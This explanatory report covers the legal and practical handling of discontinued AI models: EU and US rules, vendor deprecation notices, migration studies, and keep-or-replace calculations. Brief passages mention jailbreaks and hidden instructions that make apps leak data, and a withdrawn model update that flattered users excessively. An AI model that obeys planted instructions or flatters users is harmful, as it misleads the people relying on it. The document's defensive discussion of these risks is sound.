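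The AI Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models, which apply even if no one uses the models for anything high-risk. A company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third as much computing as went into the original model.

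A common estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations, is

compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

Full fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts the threshold at about 5 trillion. A company that fine-tunes it on 20,000 job applications of 1,500 tokens each, going through them three times, uses 90 million tokens, or about 1/56,000 of the threshold.

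If a vanished developer never published its model's training compute, the guidelines set the threshold for most models at a third of 10²³ operations, where 10²³ is the level at which they usually treat a model as general-purpose. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is about 690 billion tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. But a company well below the threshold can still be the provider of a high-risk system, because that role depends on what the system is for.

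### Security updates and the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless they expect customers to use the product for less time, and must state when that period ends at the time of sale. They must keep each security update available for at least ten years after issuing it, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.

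A manufacturer that is about to close and can no longer comply must warn the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users, but it doesn't have to find a successor. Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the support duties unless someone substantially modifies them after that date, so this law won't help most of today's orphaned models.

Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties, such as adopting a security policy and cooperating with regulators. A company that puts an open-source component into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product. It has to report any vulnerability it finds in the component to the maintainer, and if there is no maintainer, it still has to deal with the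 vulnerability.

It is doubtful whether a file of weights counts as a product on its own, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code reads. If a company sells an app with a model inside, the app is a covered product and the company has to look after all of it. A hosted model is also covered if the app needs it to work and the manufacturer is responsible for it. A company that downloads a model only for its own staff hasn't put anything on the market. Nobody has yet settled whether a jailbreak is a "vulnerability" that a manufacturer must fix, although hidden instructions that make an app leak data seem likely to count as one.

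### Compensation for missing updates

The EU's old product liability rules, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The new Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates that were needed to keep the product safe and were within their control. The Directive doesn't itself require anyone to issue updates, but manufacturers that fail to do so may have to pay compensation if somebody gets hurt.

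A claim against a company that has closed may be worthless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer or EU representative. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. If a company builds free, non-commercial open-source software into its own product, the company, not the software's developers, is liable for the resulting harm. EU countries are also allowed, but not required, to set up compensation schemes for injured people who have no solvent defendant to sue.

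The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or lost income by itself. It also doesn't apply to products in service by 9 December 2026, so a chatbot launched in 2024 stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

### US banks whose vendor stops supporting a model

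Banks have long bought statistical models from outside companies, for example to estimate who will repay a loan, and US bank supervisors have published guidance on the risks since 2011. Under the FDIC (2024) version of that guidance, banks should validate vendors' models by the same principles as their own. A vendor may keep its code secret, so the bank may have to rely more on testing how much small changes in the inputs affect the outputs, and on comparing the model with others. The bank should also keep as much knowledge in-house as possible in case the vendor closes, and have a contingency plan for a model that the vendor can no longer support.

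The supervisors replaced this text on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends validating and monitoring vendors' models, but it drops the advice to have a contingency plan and to review every model at least once a year. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that ignores it won't face criticism for that alone, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't apply to an orphaned language model.

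The Federal Reserve's 2023 *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which covers banks' dealings with other companies, says that using a supplier doesn't reduce a bank's own responsibility. It recommends planning how to move an activity to another supplier or in-house. A relationship can exist without a contract or payment, so the guidance might cover a model that a bank downloaded for free, but whether a download counts as a "business arrangement" is open to argument.

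In September 2026, the supervisors proposed replacing this 2023 guidance too. Under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what their service providers do in regulated activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance still applies because the proposal is open for public comment until 16 December (Newsroom America, *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance*, 2026).

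In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", but applies the term to quite modest systems too. The agency suggests judging risk by possible consequences, so a simple agent that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework also covers fallback processes, but creates no enforceable requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes.

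Suppose a bank's customer-service chatbot runs on a model whose vendor has closed. None of this guidance sets a deadline for replacing the model, but an examiner could still ask who is responsible for the chatbot, what it can do in customers' accounts, and how the bank would serve customers without it. Ordinary law also applies. If the bank used the model to help decide on loans, it would have to give rejected applicants specific reasons, even if it could not get them from the vendor.

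### Licences, escrow and the right to repair

Most open-weight licences supply the model "as is", with no warranty and no promise of support. This disclaimer generally prevents the deployer from suing the developer over faults. It doesn't bind an injured member of the public, because the Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from excluding their liability by contract.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow a deployer to modify the model, and this permission doesn't end when the developer closes. These licences mainly concern copyright and redistribution, as Özcan and colleagues explain. Some AI developers' own licences also restrict how people use a model. Meta's terms for Llama 4, for example, withhold the rights to its multimodal models from companies based in the EU. Özcan and colleagues point out that developers often struggle to enforce such restrictions. But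 a deployer shouldn't rely on weak enforcement, because a liquidator can sell a failed developer's rights to a company that enforces them more strictly.

A customer that pays for a model can ask for escrow before it signs. The vendor deposits the model with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the vendor becomes insolvent or ends support. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so the valuable deposit is the training data, the training code, the safety examples and the tests. The contract has to give the customer the right to use and modify them. The vendor may be unable to deposit everything, since some of the data may be personal or belong to other companies.

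The escrow agent should check that the files load and that a short training run works. Even a complete deposit won't help much if retraining costs more than buying a new model, so escrow makes most sense for small specialised models and for filters.

### A recruitment agency with a discontinued model

Suppose a recruitment agency in Rotterdam fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model to rank job applicants, using the 20,000 applications from the earlier calculation. The model's developer, which has since closed, trained it on 15 trillion tokens and released it under the Apache licence. The agency starts running the system on its own servers in March 2027.

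| Question | Likely answer | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agency the provider of a high-risk system? | Yes. It built a hiring system and uses it under its own name | Fairly settled |
| Is it also the provider of a general-purpose model? | No. Its fine-tuning is far below the threshold | Fairly settled, though the guidelines aren't binding |
| Do the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027? | Not while the design stays the same | Unsettled: yearly retraining might be a significant change |
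| Can it document the system without the developer's records? | Only its own data, changes and tests | Unsettled: a regulator might not accept tests in place of missing records |
| Does it need a written agreement with the developer? | The text requires one | Unsettled: nobody can sign it |
| Does the Cyber Resilience Act apply? | No, unless the agency sells the software for others to install | Unsettled for jailbreaks |
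| Can a rejected applicant claim under the Product Liability Directive? | Not for discrimination or lost pay alone | Settled |

The agency can't avoid the high-risk rules by calling the ranking a minor administrative step. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, but not when the system profiles people, and scoring applicants from their personal details is profiling.

Other laws apply from the first day. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. If the agency's clients interview only the ten highest-ranked applicants, the ranking could well count as one. Under equality law, if the model marks women down for career breaks, the agency can't defend itself by blaming a developer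 that has closed.

The agency should therefore test for discrimination before March 2027, and preferably prepare the AI Act documents at the same time. Otherwise, if a test in 2028 revealed a fault that only retraining could fix, retraining might make the agency subject to all the provider's duties at once, and it would have to switch the system off until it met them.

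## Replacing or retiring an unmaintained model

A vendor cannot switch off an open-weight model that runs on a deployer's own servers, so the deployer has to decide when to stop using it. Vendors of hosted models give customers a deadline, but most customers still seem to migrate late.

### What projects did when hosted models closed

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected 22,555 commits from 17,703 public GitHub repositories whose messages suggested a move away from a retired model. Software matched 5,139 commits to shutdowns announced by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already closed. Two people checked a sample of 300 and judged only 62 per cent to be real migrations. The rest were mostly updates to documentation or to lists of models. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after, and correcting for this raised the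 estimated share of migrations made after the shutdown from 72 to 82 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 79 to 84).

A late migration doesn't always mean that a service broke. Of the real migrations after a shutdown, the checkers classed 40 per cent as repairs to a working product, 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14 per cent as tidying. Some of the projects were probably not in use. In other cases the old name kept working. For example, when Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, it pointed the name at the next version. However, the figures can't include projects that broke and nobody fixed.

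Projects were more likely to migrate before the shutdown when vendors gave longer notice. About 13 per cent of migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, came after the shutdown, compared with 86 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku, which had 60 days. Kim's estimates imply that doubling the notice is associated with 61 to 65 per cent lower odds of a late migration.

The association between longer notice and fewer late migrations is fairly weak because it rests on 13 retirements. Anthropic gave short notice and OpenAI mostly gave long notice, so differences between their customers could explain part of it. Leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which may have made people plan ahead. GPT-4 Vision Preview had six months' notice, yet 97 per cent of migrations from it were late.

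In 94 per cent of migrations, developers edited source code, not just settings or documentation. Kim takes this to mean that the model's name was hard-coded. The median migration added 6 lines for applications that only send prompts and 693 lines for those with a fine-tuned model. About 8 per cent of real migrations involved a silent failure. For example, one program identified every dog as a golden retriever when its model was missing.

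Experience didn't seem to help much with migrating on time. In the 85 repositories that went through at least two retirements, 73 per cent of migrations were late the first time, and the same share were late afterwards.

### Notice and replacement policies

The four largest vendors of hosted models differ in how much warning they give and in what happens on the last day.

| Vendor | Notice | At the end | Fine print |
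|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for general models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity | Fine-tuned versions close with their base model |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days, plus a "not sooner than" date for active models | Requests fail | Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services set their own dates |
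| Google (Gemini API) | From 103 days to none in 2026 | Google often sends requests to a newer model | The price and the answers can change |
| Microsoft | Retirement date set at launch, 18 months ahead | Requests fail | Only existing customers can use the model from month 12 |

Vendors don't always give customers the published minimum. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, giving three months' notice for models that seem to qualify for six. Microsoft promises to keep models available for 18 months after launch, but its June 2026 schedule listed only about 12 for GPT-5.4. Both companies' policies allow them to retire models faster for safety or security reasons.

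Google's practice of redirecting requests keeps programs running but changes the model they use. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. When it announced the model's deprecation on 8 October, it was already redirecting requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September it said that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". It gave notice for two of them on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, and began redirecting requests for them on 1 December. A customer who missed the announcement would have no outage to alert them, but the answers they received and their bill would change.

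Hosts can also retire the same model on different dates. Microsoft's June schedule had GPT-4.1 retiring in October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. But Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions running until October 2027, while OpenAI will retire them with the base model in January 2027. A deployer should therefore take its dates from the company that serves the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains how customers can export a record of the models each API key has used, which helps them find forgotten programs.

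Hosting providers drop open-weight models too. Google Cloud gave three months' notice that it would stop serving 16 of them, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's R1-0528, on 21 October 2026. It pointed customers to instructions for running the models themselves.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring old models back, and it hopes to do so for some of them, but it hasn't promised to. It explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

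A deployer gets very little from this promise. It doesn't receive the files and can't demand access to them, and the commitment ends if the company closes, when customers would have nobody else to ask. Anthropic also writes a report on each model it retires, but the report centres on interviews in which staff ask the model about its development and record any preferences it expresses. A list of the model's known faults would be more useful to a deployer.

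### What a vendor should leave behind

Most of the problems described in earlier sections would be less severe if developers of open-weight models ended support properly. That would involve five things, none very expensive for a company that is still solvent.

Developers should first set a firm date for ending support. Google's handling of Gemini 2.0 Flash shows the risk of a movable one. Google postponed the model's shutdown, and Kim found that migrations continued at a nearly constant 23 to 29 a week from February to July, with no rush before either deadline. For downloaded weights, the date should mark when the developer will stop reading fault reports and updating its filters.

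A final test report would give every deployer the same baseline. It should cover the final weights, list known faults and the jailbreaks that still work, and include the test cases so that deployers can repeat the tests on their own compressed or fine-tuned copies. Because publishing working jailbreaks would also help attackers, the developer could publish only their success rates and send the prompts to deployers and filter makers who ask for them.

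The report is more useful when it comes with a matching filter, a guard model that the developer tested together with the final weights. The developer should publish the filter's recommended threshold and, where the law allows, its training data. Without that data, deployers can't easily retrain the filter when new attacks appear.

To reserve the model's name, the developer only has to keep its Hugging Face account open, even if it transfers the models elsewhere. It should also publish a hash for every file and sign the files while somebody still holds the signing key.

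Finally, a foundation, a university or a company that depends on the model could take over its repository and the address for security reports. The new maintainer may be unable to retrain the model, but it can pass on warnings and keep the loading code working. If nobody volunteers, the developer should say so on the model's page. Meta has done parts of this for Llama by providing documentation and a filter that deployers can download, but it has given no date.

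### Setting retirement triggers

Without a vendor's deadline, a deployer of an orphaned model can postpone replacement for ever. It should decide in advance what would make it stop, because after an incident the people who built the service will be tempted to argue that the failure was a one-off. The housing association's list might look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The chatbot shows one tenant's details to another | Cut off its access to records the same day, and decide on replacement within a month |
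| More than 9 of 300 fresh test cases fail in two rounds running | Start replacing the model |
| The runtime stops getting security fixes and the model won't run on a newer one | Isolate the server, and replace the model within 90 days |
| The filter misses an agreed share of harmful test cases even after an update | Remove the chatbot's tools until another filter passes |
| Nobody will sign for another year of use | Retire the model |

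The numbers are a matter of judgement, and a model that only sorts invoices could have looser ones. The association should also set a date to decide again even if nothing goes wrong, and write down who can order a shutdown, including at weekends.

### Choosing a successor

A deployer that replaces an unmaintained model with a hosted one will have to switch again when the vendor retires the new model. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report a median life of 16.4 months for 22 retired models from three providers, so a deployer that adopts a model six months after release might have about ten months before switching. An open-weight successor will stay available, but it will need the same tests and filters as the old model, and its developer may also stop maintaining it.

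A recommended replacement can behave very differently from the model it replaces. The hosting company Groq advised customers using Llama 3.3 70B to move to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When Ku and Siddiqui compared the two models' answers to 50 approve-or-decline cases, the decision changed in 19 of them (38 per cent). Llama approved 23 cases and gpt-oss approved 6. The comparison has flaws, because they made it after the data had been collected and the two models ran with different settings. But random variation is an unlikely explanation, since repeating the same case on the same model changed the decision in only 2 per cent of case-and-model pairs. For the recruitment agency, a shift of that size would change who gets interviews.

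Practical limits can rule out an otherwise good successor. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on a Google forum, the operator of a family wellness app wrote that it had to process data in Canada and that none of the recommended replacements seemed to be available there. Google added Canadian processing for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 9 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Before testing a successor, a deployer should check where it can run, what its licence permits and whether it can still be fine-tuned. OpenAI, for example, will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-serve customers in January 2027.

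### Comparing the old and new models

The deployer should run its baseline test cases on both the old and new models, each with the filter and prompt it would use in practice. It may need to rewrite the prompt for the new model, set the filter's threshold again, and retrain any adapter or probe. The deployer should keep the test cases in its own storage. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them.

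In the earlier example, the old model failed 9 of 300 cases and the new one failed 6. If they had no failures in common, only those 15 cases help to show which model is better, because both models passed the other 285. If the models were equally good, each of the 15 failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 6 would happen about 61 per cent of the time. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen only about 3.5 per cent of the time, so 12 failures by the old model and 3 by the new one would be reasonable evidence that the new model is better.

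Some failures should count for more than others. The association could name 20 cases that the successor model must pass, such as refusing to reveal a neighbour's arrears. Better answers on other topics, such as bin collections, would not make up for failing one of these cases.

Both models should then receive each live message, but tenants should see only the old model's answer, and the software should record the new model's tool calls without carrying them out. According to baeke.info's (2026) account of Microsoft's migration process, a new model may write longer summaries, leave out fields that other programs need or call tools in a different order, while the error rate stays the same. The association should therefore compare the length and format of the answers and read a sample of cases where the two models disagree.

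### Moving users and keeping a way back

Once the new model has passed its tests, the deployer can move users to it in stages, starting with routine subjects such as repair appointments. The deployer should assign each tenant to one model so that nobody gets conflicting answers within a conversation.

The length of each stage should depend on the number of messages the new model handles. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one message in 1,000, the association needs about 3,000 messages. If the chatbot gets 1,000 messages a day, that takes 60 days with 5 per cent going to the new model and 12 days with 25 per cent. A short first stage will reveal only common faults, so staff should keep looking for rare ones after everyone has moved to the new model.

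The old model should stay ready to take over during this time, with its filter, prompt and runtime unchanged. It also keeps its old weaknesses, so this arrangement needs an end date, perhaps three months after the last tenant moves. If the new model changes how the association stores conversations or repair requests, the old one must be able to read the new records to take over. Customers of a hosted model may be unable to return to the old one. For example, since 1 December, requests to the Gemini API for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

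When the period ends, staff should cancel the old model's credentials, shut down its server and search the code for its name. In 26 per cent of the migrations that Kim studied, developers had to change the name in three or more files. Any script that still calls the old model should fail and alert someone rather than return a default answer.

### Archiving or deleting the weights

The deployer then has to choose between archiving the weights and deleting them. An archive is useful when someone may later question one of the model's decisions. The AI Act's ten-year rule covers a provider's documents, but Ku and Siddiqui point out that it doesn't require anyone to keep the model itself in working order. If the Rotterdam agency deletes its ranking model in 2029 and a regulator asks about it in 2032, the agency could show what the model decided but not test whether a different age or name would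 have changed the result.

A usable archive contains the weights, their hashes, the runtime, the prompt, the settings, the filter and the last test results. Staff should keep it offline and load it about once a year to check that it still works. They should do this on an isolated machine, because the archived runtime will contain known security holes by then.

Fine-tuned weights need more caution. The association trained its adapter on 2,000 repair requests, and the adapter may be able to reproduce parts of them. The association should delete the adapter and every backup unless it has a specific reason to keep them, such as an open complaint. Deleting its copy of Llama would not protect anyone, because other people have the same files.

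### A keep-or-replace calculation

The housing association can compare the yearly cost of keeping its model with the cost of replacing it. Replacement saves money if

*T* × [(*S*₁ − *S*₂) + (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L*] > *M*

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the yearly costs of safeguards for the old and new models, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly chances of a serious incident with each, *L* is the loss from one incident, *M* is the cost of migration, and *T* is the number of years the new model will stay in use. The figures below are invented and assume that a day of staff time costs £300.

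| | Keep the old model | Use the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Four rounds of safety tests | £4,800 | £4,800 |
| Yearly filter upkeep | £3,000 | £1,500 |
| Keeping the runtime safe | £3,000 | £900 |
| Expected loss from incidents, at £40,000 each | £4,000 (10% chance) | £1,600 (4% chance) |
| Total a year | £14,800 | £8,800 |

The new model saves £6,000 a year. Migration takes 50 days of staff time, which costs £15,000, mostly for retraining the adapter and testing. The association recovers that cost after two and a half years. If it expects to use the new model for three years, it should replace the old one, but it would save only £3,000 overall, and several changes would reverse that decision.

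| Change to one assumption | Net saving from replacement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | £3,000 | Replace |
| The new model lasts 16 months | −£7,000 | Keep |
| Migration costs £25,000 | −£7,000 | Keep |
| The old model's yearly incident chance is 5% | −£3,000 | Keep |
| The old model's yearly incident chance is 25% | £21,000 | Replace |

The association can estimate the migration cost fairly well by doing a week of the work. The chance of an incident is much harder to estimate, and the decision depends on whether it is above or below 7.5 per cent a year. The association cannot tell from a test of 300 cases whether the chance is 5 or 10 per cent. Estimating the loss is also partly a moral judgement, because tenants bear most of the harm from a leak, and the association should include that harm even if nobody sues.

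A third option is to keep the old model but remove its access to tenancy records, which might reduce the cost of an incident to £5,000. Keeping the model would then cost £11,300 a year, compared with £13,800 for the new model with its migration cost spread over three years. This option is cheaper as long as looking up records by hand adds less than £2,500 a year in staff time. Its cost also doesn't depend much on the incident estimate, which is a good reason to prefer it when that estimate is a guess.

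These sums leave out the cost of running the models. At Gemini 4 Hydrogen's listed prices, 1,000 messages a day would cost about $1,640 a year, assuming 1,500 tokens in and 300 out for each. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the price of a given quality of output falls by about 70 per cent a year, so waiting a year might cut the annual bill by about $1,150. A company with millions of messages could save enough to make waiting sensible, but the association would save too little to justify another year with a model it would otherwise replace.

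### Reasons to keep an old model

Researchers may need an old model to repeat an experiment, and auditors may need it to examine a past decision. Both can use an archived copy on an isolated machine, so these needs seldom justify keeping the model in service. The archived copy may not reproduce every answer exactly, even with the same weights. In Ku and Siddiqui's data, which came from a hosted service, the wording of the model's reasons varied between identical runs more often than its decision did.

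A better argument for keeping the old model is that the deployer knows its faults. After three years of tests and complaints, staff know which questions it gets wrong and have rules for them, whereas a successor will have faults that nobody at the association has seen. This argument is strong when the work and the inputs stay the same, as with the invoice sorter, but weaker for a public chatbot, because staff can predict little from old results about how it will handle new attacks or new kinds of question. Staff can also find many of the successor's faults by running both models side by side before tenants depend on it.

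Users' attachment to a model can also complicate its retirement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it there in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that had used the hashtag #keep4o. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent. These figures describe campaigners and don't show how many ordinary users felt the same way.

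Some of these users had built years of work or daily support around the model, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as merely resistant to change. But their attachment doesn't make the model safe. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively, and the people most attached to a model may also be the ones it could harm most. They can reasonably expect a longer overlap between the old model and its replacement, a chance to export their conversations, and help setting up the replacement. OpenAI gave business customers a longer overlap by keeping GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks after removing it for everyone else.
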